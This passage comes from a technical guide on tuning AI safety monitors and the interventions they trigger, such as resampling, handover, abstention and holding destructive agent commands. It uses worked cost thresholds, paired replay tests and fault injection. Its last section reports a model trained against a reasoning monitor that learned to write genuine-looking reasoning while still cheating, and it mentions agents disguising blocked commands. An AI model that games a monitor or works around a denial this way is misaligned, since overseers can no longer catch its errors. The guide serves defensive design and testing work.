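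Delay changes these limits. If waiting for the fallback model adds a loss of 2 for the user, handing over has the lowest expected loss only between 0.020 and 0.047. If the fallback can't finish within the lead time plus any time the buffer adds, the designer has to remove it from the list. Resampling then has the lowest expected loss up to 0.029, and abstaining does above that.

The same formula applies to slower checks. Suppose a pharmacist's review costs 5, misses 5% of bad answers and rejects 2% of harmless ones, and the system abstains after a rejection. Then e = 0.95, B = 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and D = 5, and review has the lowest expected cost when the probability of a bad answer is between 4.7% and 8.0%. Below that range a handover is good enough, and above it the answer is so likely to be bad that a review isn't worthwhile. If a long queue raised the cost of a review to 6, review would never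 be the best choice. Doctors face a similar decision about diagnostic tests. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease, one above which testing is better than withholding treatment and a higher one above which treating without a test is better than testing.

### When the fallback is less reliable than expected

The limits depend heavily on e, which designers often have to guess.

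| Share of harm that a handover averts | Handing over is cheapest when p is |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0–6.5% |
| 80% | 2.0–3.4% |
| 75% | Never |

A handover is worthwhile only if it averts at least about 77% of the harm. In the earlier example of two models whose errors had a correlation of 0.25, the fallback repaired only 58% of the main model's errors, so with these figures the system would do better without the handover. Resampling stops being worthwhile if it averts less than 30% of the harm, which could happen when the model doesn't know the right answer.

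If the system can try several interventions in turn, their order depends on why answers fail. Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, studied this problem for faulty devices such as printers. They assume that exactly one part is broken, and that the repairer can tell after each repair whether the device works. The cheapest plan on average is then to try repairs in decreasing order of

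probability of success / cost.

Suppose every wrong dose comes from either an unlucky draw, which only resampling fixes, or a missing fact, which only a handover fixes. Resampling uses 1 unit of resources, a handover uses 3, and the system tries the second intervention if the first fails. It should resample first if more than a quarter of wrong doses come from unlucky draws. If only 20% do, handing over first uses 3.2 units on average and resampling first uses 3.4.

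Unlike the repairer, a monitor can mistake a failure for a success, which counts against plans that involve many retries, even cheap ones.

### Why the monitor and the intervention need joint tuning

The value of e has to come from flagged cases. If spoiling an answer does as much harm as repairing one does good, steering in the Sing Team's medical test does more good than harm overall when more than about 13% of answers are wrong. Among the steered answers, it made about 15% of the wrong ones safe and spoiled 6.8% of the safe ones, so steering a flagged answer is worthwhile only if that answer has at least a 31% chance of being wrong. A designer who applied the 13% threshold to individual answers would steer many that were better left alone.

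The timing of flags also affects e. In the driving experiment by Pandya and colleagues, e was close to zero when the monitor flagged collisions too late, even though the recovery policy was good.

An intervention with little downside justifies a low threshold. In the worked example, a system that could only abstain would act at p = 0.0099, and one that could resample would act at a seventh of that. The designer therefore has to choose the interventions before setting the monitor's threshold. Anthropic, for example, can tolerate some false alarms from Claude Code's classifier because each one usually leads to a single retry.

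Changing the threshold can't fix an intervention that does more harm than good. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 on one agent answering research questions. The agent succeeded on 57% of tasks without intervention and on 43% to 54% with it, depending on the threshold. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on track to succeed. The researchers recommend not intervening in those steps. If an intervention causes a larger share of successful runs to fail than it causes failing runs to succeed, they recommend running the task twice and choosing the better result. On these questions, a perfect choice between two runs would have raised the success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points, compared with 4 to 8 for intervening only on runs that were going to fail.

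A failed intervention also changes p for the next one. Suppose 0.2% of requests are hard, and the model answers those badly 30% of the time and never answers the others badly. A new draft for a hard request is then good 70% of the time, which matches e = 0.7 in the worked example. Suppose also that the monitor flags 90% of bad drafts and 10% of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent.

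| Drafts flagged in a row | p for the latest draft | Cheapest choice | Cheapest choice with no fallback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | Resample | Resample |
| 2 | 1.8% | Hand over | Resample |
| 3 | 5.8% | Hand over | Abstain |

The system should resample once and hand over to the fallback model at the second flag. If it has no fallback model, it should resample twice and then abstain. But a monitor that reacts to the topic will flag every draft, good or bad, so repeated flags won't raise p. A system that relied on p alone might resample forever, so it also needs a fixed cap on the number of resamples.

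A designer with enough past cases can choose all the thresholds together by finding the combination with the lowest total cost. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues did this for loan applications, traffic fines and unemployment benefits, using cases held out from the predictor's training. With a single alarm, the tuned threshold nearly always cost less than never intervening, always intervening, or intervening at a predicted probability of 50%. Waiting until the score had stayed high for several events sometimes cut costs by 20% or more, but in most settings it was best not to wait.

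Adding more thresholds sometimes made results worse because the thresholds overfitted the tuning cases. This risk is greater for rare harms, where the designer may have only a few examples of the harm. Tuning one or two numbers and calculating the rest from the formula is safer in that situation.

### The policy in pseudocode

The following procedure runs after a flag. The flagged text or command is x, and "continue" is an option for which e, B and D are all zero.

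```
hold x
repeat up to MAX_TRIES times:
    if x breaks a hard limit: leave the loop
    p = chance that x is bad, given all flags on this request
    options = choices that are under their own retry caps and
              can finish before (deadline - time for last resort)
    choice = option with the lowest p(1 - e)H + (1 - p)B + D
    if choice is "continue": release x and stop
    if choice is "abstain": leave the loop
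    x = result of choice
    if x breaks no hard limit and passes the monitor:
        release x and stop
run the last resort
```

The procedure reserves time for the last resort, so a slow handover can't use up the seconds needed to send a fixed message or reach a safe stopping state. As in the earlier sections, the last resort must not depend on a model, MAX_TRIES includes any attempts the user starts, and a minimum dwell time applies after a handover.

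OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes a second agent that reviews risky commands in Codex. Codex interrupts the main agent after the reviewer denies three commands in a row, or ten of the last 50. The second limit catches an agent that mixes dangerous commands with harmless ones. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. In the procedure above, a timeout should likewise keep x on hold without raising p. A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too.

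### A medical chatbot

Suppose one in 100 answers from a medical chatbot is harmful, and the service uses the Sing Team's monitor. The earlier figures for three false-alarm limits give p for each range of scores. The last column uses the costs from the worked example.

| Monitor's score | Share of answers | p | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold for 1% false alarms | 1% | 11% | Abstain |
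| Between the thresholds for 1% and 5% | 4% | 4.9% | Hand over |
| Between the thresholds for 5% and 10% | 5% | 3.8% | Hand over |
| Below all three thresholds | 90% | 0.5% | Resample |

At the loosest threshold, the monitor's overall precision is 5%. This is an average over the highest scores, where abstaining is best, and the lower ones, where a handover is best. The designer should therefore use a separate value of p for each range of scores.

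Even answers below all three thresholds have a p nearly four times the limit for resampling, because this monitor misses about half of harmful answers. It is therefore worth applying a low-overhead safeguard to every answer, provided it works equally well on answers the monitor didn't flag. Checking each dose against a table of permitted intervals is better than resampling everything, because the table check doesn't miss the same harmful answers as the monitor.

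H also varies with the question. If an answer about the history of methotrexate has p = 4.9% and H = 20, the system should continue, because at that H even resampling isn't worthwhile when p is below 6.7%. If an answer that gives a methotrexate dose has the same p but H = 10,000, the system should abstain. The designer could have software detect sentences with drug names and doses and use a higher H for them.

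Abstaining doesn't always prevent all the harm. The patient with mouth sores who gets no advice may keep taking the drug every day. Suppose no answer does this patient 200 units of harm, whether or not the withheld answer was good. With H = 1,000, abstaining then has e = 0.8 and B = 210, so handing over is better at every value of p. The pre-approved emergency message changes this by giving the patient safe advice when the system withholds its own answer.

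### A coding agent about to delete a table

In the address migration, the agent wants to delete the old table, and software has found that the new table has 200 fewer addresses. Let one unit be a minute of an engineer's time, and suppose that losing the addresses would do 5,000 units of harm. The system has four options, with invented values for e, B and D.

| Option | e | B | D | Cost at p = 50% | Cost at p = 0.1% |
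|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the command | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 5 |
| Block it and ask the agent for a safer way | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 501 | 2 |
| Keep the table and send tonight's backup to another disk | 0.99 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Ask the database engineer first | 0.95 | 0 | 15 | 140 | 15 |

With these figures, keeping the table has the lowest expected loss whenever p is above about 0.9%. The missing addresses make a high p reasonable, so the system should keep the table. Keeping it also removes the 18:00 deadline, so the engineer can investigate the next morning.

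Running the command has the lowest expected loss only when p is below 0.025%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of bad deletions is that low, a designer would need about 12,000 similar deletions with no bad ones. Few teams have such a record, so the system should never run a permanent deletion directly, whether or not the monitor flags it.

The estimate for asking the engineer is based on a careful review, but the testers hired by Anthropic caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the engineer catches the same share (e = 0.136), the cost of asking at p = 50% rises from 140 to about 2,175, which is only slightly less than the cost of running the command.

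Blocking an action causes little disruption if the agent can find another way to do the task. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed review, and the reviewer denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Seven cases are too few for a reliable estimate of B, but they also report that Codex recovers from more than half of denials across its internal use. Codex's instructions prohibit the agent from pursuing the same outcome through a workaround, since an agent that merely disguised the command would lower e.

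Checking what a command would destroy improves the estimates of both p and H. When a command could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code first shows its classifier which changes exist. If there are none, the command can't destroy unsaved work.

### When nobody knows H

Designers can rarely say whether a wrong dose is 100 or 10,000 times as bad as a needless resample, but they can calculate how much the difference matters. The next table covers the three interventions from the worked example.

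| H | Start resampling at | Start handing over at | Start abstaining at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4% | 9.1% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.14% | 0.99% | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.014% | 0.10% | 0.70% |

If B doesn't depend on H and delay causes no loss, changing H moves the thresholds but doesn't reorder the interventions. It also can't make a handover worthwhile if the fallback averts less than 77% of the harm. The designer can therefore choose and order the interventions before anyone agrees on a value for H.

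The designer can set thresholds that are close to the best in every case. At p = 0.5%, the costs are as follows.

| Choice | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 | Largest excess over the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.5 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| Resample | 1.1 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Hand over | 3.0 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Abstain | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

Handing over is reasonable when H could be anywhere in this range, because it is never more than 2.5 worse than the best choice. Underestimating H usually loses more than overestimating it. A designer who assumes H is 100 when it is 10,000 loses 42, while the opposite mistake loses 2.5.

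A severity scale can help people agree on rough values of H. Anthropic graded harm in Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10, where 0 is a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is leaking a company's entire source code. A designer could assign a value of H to each level and check whether multiplying or dividing all the values by ten changes any decision.

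This approach is unreliable for catastrophes. Suppose H is 1,000 in 99% of cases and a million in the rest. The average is about 11,000, and more than 90% of it comes from the rare cases, whose size and frequency are the hardest to estimate. If H is ten million, the system should abstain whenever p is above 7 in a million. Confirming that p is below that threshold would take more than 400,000 similar cases without a bad one.

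For such harms, the designer should set a hard limit that no score or estimated benefit can override. In Wan and colleagues' certified sets, for example, the verifier rejects any action outside the set, however useful it might be. Anthropic has Claude Code apply users' own rules for forbidden commands before its classifier runs. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at the robotics company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and its contents.

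A hard limit also blocks legitimate actions, so it should cover only a narrow category that ordinary software can recognise reliably. A program can enforce "Never delete a table without a verified backup" by checking for the backup, but enforcing "Never give dangerous medical advice" again depends on a fallible monitor to recognise such advice. For the chatbot, the designer could instead forbid any methotrexate dose that doesn't match the stored table.

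## Testing the monitor and the intervention together

The thresholds in the previous section depend on how much harm an intervention prevents and how many good answers it spoils. The designer has to measure both on flagged cases, which means testing the whole process from the flag to the final outcome.

### Running each case from the same prefix

1. Run the main model on realistic cases with the monitor on and the interventions off. At the first flag, save the text, the monitor's running scores and, for an agent, the files and databases it can change.
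2. From that point, let the model continue several times without any intervention.
3. Restore the saved state and continue equally often with the intervention on, including any later flags, retries and handovers.
4. Have people who don't know which runs included the intervention label the final outcomes.
5. Compare the outcomes, delays and costs.

Cases without a flag need only one run, because the intervention never acts on them. Someone still has to label a sample of them to find the monitor's misses.

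*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) explains that two runs are a true pair only if they share an identical history and differ in one deliberate change. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, apply this standard to agents in a simulated back office for an online shop. Another model picks one action in a failed run and chooses a replacement. The software replays all the earlier actions and confirms that each result matches the recording exactly before it makes the change. The agent then continues five times from the new action and five times from the original.

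The runs from the original action serve as a control. When the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step without changing anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Anyone who compared the intervention only with the recorded failure would have credited the intervention with those successes.

Testing a monitor on finished runs can also make it look better than it is. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when its input included the whole run and the fact that it had failed, but by 31 points when it monitored the same runs step by step, without information about how they would end. In the step-by-step test, it often intervened too early, and the agent could then repeat its mistake.

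The live test also included 25 runs that were going to succeed. Each of the five models tested intervened on one to eight of these, with almost no effect on success. This is weak evidence that false alarms are harmless, because Canale and Soulis kept only successful runs that succeeded again in at least 80% of replays. The test therefore probably excluded runs that a small disturbance could have spoiled.

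### An accurate monitor with a harmful intervention

Suppose an agent completes 800 of 1,000 tasks. Its monitor has a 10% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, which typically corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96, so it flags 180 of the 200 failing tasks and 80 of the 800 successful ones. Of the flagged tasks, the intervention repairs a fifth of the failing ones but spoils three-quarters of the successful ones.

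| | Good with the intervention | Bad with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Good without it** | 740 kept | 60 spoiled |
| **Bad without it** | 36 repaired | 164 left bad |

The success rate falls from 80% to 77.6%. Of the 164 failing tasks that went unfixed, the monitor missed only 20, and the intervention failed on the other 144. Improving the monitor would therefore help less than improving the intervention. If the intervention spoiled only a quarter of the successful tasks it acted on, it would spoil 20, and the system would have a net gain of 16 successful tasks.

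Only the 96 tasks that changed show whether the intervention helps or harms. If the intervention were equally likely to repair or spoil a task, a split at least as bad as 60 to 36 would occur about 1% of the time. A spoiled task may do more harm than a repaired one does good, so the designer should report both counts as well as the difference, as Goel and colleagues did with rescued and broken answers.

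### Training the trigger on paired outcomes

Paired runs can also be used to train a system to decide when to intervene. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks in a simulated household. From each saved prefix, they compared letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Among prefixes with a predicted failure probability above 0.7, handing the task to an expert was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating the failure score couldn't separate these cases, because recalibration doesn't change how the score ranks them.

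The researchers then used the same inputs and type of predictor, but trained the predictor on the value of handing over instead of on failure. The average loss compared with the best available action fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, the system could hand tasks over to GPT-5.4. A system triggered by the failure score handed over 48% of tasks and completed 37%. One trained on paired outcomes handed over 35% and completed 45%. The benefit was much smaller on arithmetic and factual questions, where the intervention was to have the same model check its own answer.

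### Recovering the outcomes that an intervention hides

When a system stops an answer, nobody sees how it would have ended. If a medical chatbot stops 1,090 answers a day, its log looks the same whether 90 of them would have been dangerous or only nine. People can read unflagged answers in full, but this doesn't tell them how often the flags were correct.

The system can recover the missing outcomes by finishing a sample of flagged continuations in a sandbox, an isolated copy whose output never reaches the user. It can estimate the probability of harm by generating several continuations from each prefix, as in the Sing Team's forecasting test. The sandbox needs strict access controls because some of the finished text may be dangerous.

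An agent's sandbox also needs working copies of its files and databases, and stand-ins for services such as e-mail and payments. Some things can't be reproduced, such as how a real customer would have replied. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, therefore records whether a branch was run or its outcome only estimated. Its possible outcomes include "over-refusal" and "indeterminate", so testers don't have to classify every case as safe or unsafe.

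For text, labelling usually takes more resources than computing. Finishing each of the chatbot's 1,090 flagged answers eight times would produce 8,720 continuations and take less than 1% of the compute needed to answer a million requests. Pharmacists would need 436 hours to label them at three minutes each. Labelling one continuation from each of 400 randomly chosen flags would take 20 hours. If 32 of these were dangerous, the monitor's estimated precision would be 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 11%.

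Agents' tasks take longer to finish. In the household experiment, running both the agent and the expert from a prefix took 2.08 times as much compute as running the agent alone. In a separate test with four possible actions, Zhang and colleagues ran only the quarter of the extra branches where the predictor was least certain, and kept 92% of the improvement. A designer who wants to estimate precision should choose cases at random instead, because the uncertain ones aren't typical.

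If a bad answer would do little harm, the service can instead release a small random share of flagged answers and observe what happens, but this would be unacceptable for answers about drug doses.

### Testing when the flag comes

In most collections of unsafe answers, the harm begins almost immediately, so a monitor can score well by reacting to the question. The Sing Team built SingStreamBench, described in *SingProbe Technical Report*, to test whether a monitor leaves harmless text unflagged and then flags promptly when harm begins.

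| Tier | Test case | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary question and answer | Flag only if the answer becomes unsafe |
| 1 | Harmful question, safe refusal | No flag |
| 2 | Safe opening, safe continuation | No flag |
| 3 | Background or disclaimer, then an unsafe answer | Flag when the unsafe part begins |
| 4 | Background text before the question, unsafe answer | Flag when the unsafe part begins |
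| 5 | Several questions, with safe text before the unsafe answer | Flag when the unsafe part begins |

A language model finds where harm begins by reading the first sentence, then the first two, and so on until the text becomes unsafe. The onset is the start of the last sentence added. People checked all 210 cases in the main set, and a larger set contains 2,428.

The benchmark gives each monitor two AUROC scores. One measures how well the monitor separates unsafe answers from safe ones, and the other measures how well it separates tokens after the onset from harmless tokens.

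| Monitor | AUROC for answers | AUROC for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kelp, as reproduced by the Sing Team | 0.994 | 0.909 |
| SingProbe | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict setting | 0.962 | 0.868 |

Kelp is slightly better than SingProbe at identifying unsafe answers but clearly worse at locating the harm. But the token score, like the timing comparison in *NExT-Guard*, counts correct early forecasts as errors. To test a forecasting monitor fairly, the designer has to generate several continuations from the point of the early flag and count how many become unsafe.

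Neither score shows how the monitor performs at the threshold a service will use. To measure that, the designer should count timely flags, late flags and misses, as Kavumba and colleagues did. The test must also include safe answers, because a monitor that flagged every answer at its first token would otherwise get a perfect result. The deadline for a timely flag should match the service's buffer. With the 52-token buffer from the earlier example, it would be 12 tokens after the onset.

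*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) shows why it matters to count the harmless answers a monitor interrupts. Its monitor interrupted 95% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 88% of the harmful text, but at the same threshold it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. Yu and colleagues also measure false alarms per answer, counting a harmless answer as a false alarm if any part of it is flagged.

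### Breaking parts of the system on purpose

The paired test assumes that the monitor, the fallback and the reviewer all work. In fault injection, testers disable or corrupt one part at a time and check that the system still reaches a safe outcome.

| Fault | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback unavailable | Return an overload error, or an empty reply after a long wait | The system sends the fixed message or reaches a safe stopping state in time |
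| Monitor slow | Delay its scores by several seconds | Unchecked text stays in the buffer and commands stay on hold |
| Reviewer absent | Leave escalations unanswered | The default action starts early enough to finish before the deadline |
| Context corrupted | Put a false result into an earlier step | The system detects it, or rebuilds the context from confirmed facts |

Empty replies are a realistic fault. In the *ReplayRCA* tests, models returned no valid answer in 14 of 806 attempts because their reasoning used up the 64,000-token limit. A fallback model could fail in the same way while appearing to work normally.

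A broken monitor is dangerous if it keeps returning low scores, because the system will treat them as evidence of safety. Zheng and colleagues recommend that components also report when they are working poorly. Testers should therefore try both delaying the monitor's score and freezing it at zero, and check that the system detects the fault.

To corrupt the context realistically, testers should carry the false result through the later steps. Goel and colleagues did this in their arithmetic problems, recalculating every later step from the wrong number. In the address migration, testers could change the count of copied addresses in an early report and in every summary based on it. The fallback should then count the addresses in both tables instead of relying on the summaries.

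Tests should introduce some faults together, because an overloaded server could slow the monitor and make the fallback unavailable at the same time, leaving only the last resort.

### How much a clean test proves

If a system fails with probability p, it passes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate consistent with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For a large n, it is approximately

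p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

The 3/n limit used earlier comes from the rule of three. A test with no failures in 3,000 trials supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. One failure raises the limit to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%.

The trials have to test the part that the claim is about. If the monitor flagged only 150 of the 3,000 cases, the test included only 150 trials of the intervention, and the intervention's failure rate could be as high as 2%. Thirty continuations from each of 100 prompts aren't 3,000 independent trials either, because continuations from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

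Small test sets give imprecise estimates of false-alarm rates. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) reports that its system interrupted one of 225 harmless videos, a rate of 0.4% with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 2.47%. A monitor with no false alarms on 210 harmless answers, the size of SingStreamBench's main set, could still have a false-alarm rate of 1.4%.

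### Warning signs in operation

Users' requests change after a test, and so do models. Four signs suggest that the test results no longer apply.

| Sign | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retries per request rise | Harder requests, a shift in the monitor's scores, or an intervention that causes new errors | Finish a sample of the first flagged drafts in the sandbox |
| Control switches repeatedly within a task | The return threshold is too close to the flag threshold, or the flagged text is still in context | Replay the task with a longer dwell time or a clean context |
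| Users reword flagged requests | False alarms, or attempts to get a harmful answer | Label the continuation of the original request |
| Reviewers approve almost everything | Most flags are false, or reviewers have stopped paying attention | Insert test cases that reviewers should reject |

The intervention itself can increase retries. Vasudev and colleagues found that undoing an agent's first action often made it abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search. This triggered more interventions until the agent had used up its limit of three. An operator who saw only the number of flags might conclude that the tasks had become harder.

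### When training changes what the monitor sees

A model trained on a monitor's scores can learn to avoid flags without improving its answers. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult mathematics problems. A second model monitored the Qwen model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, and training rewarded both task success and a favourable score from the monitor. The Qwen model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while its output still cheated. Adding a reward for reasoning that carries information about the output reduced this behaviour.

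*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites earlier work that had the same problem, and other work in which using a monitor's judgments as the reward led only to improvements that were limited or specific to that monitor. The paper instead uses a training signal that doesn't depend on any monitor's judgments.

Training can also make monitoring easier. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of tasks that differed in one deliberate change. All three training methods generally helped monitors detect the effect of that change from the model's reasoning. They also found that a common measure overstates detection because it counts behaviour that would have occurred without the change.

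These experiments used monitors that read written reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about probes. They also don't test the common practice of filtering a model's answers with a monitor and training the next version on the answers it doesn't flag. Filtering creates a milder form of the same risk. In the first section's table of 1,000 answers, the monitor leaves 840 unflagged, 30 of them bad. A model trained on those 840 would see fewer bad answers, but every bad one would be a kind the monitor misses. The model's remaining errors could therefore be harder for that monitor to catch.

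After any such training, the designer should repeat the paired test on the new model and have people label fresh unflagged answers. A second monitor that played no part in the training is a useful comparison. If the original monitor's flags fall much faster than the second monitor's, the model may have learned to avoid flags rather than to avoid errors.
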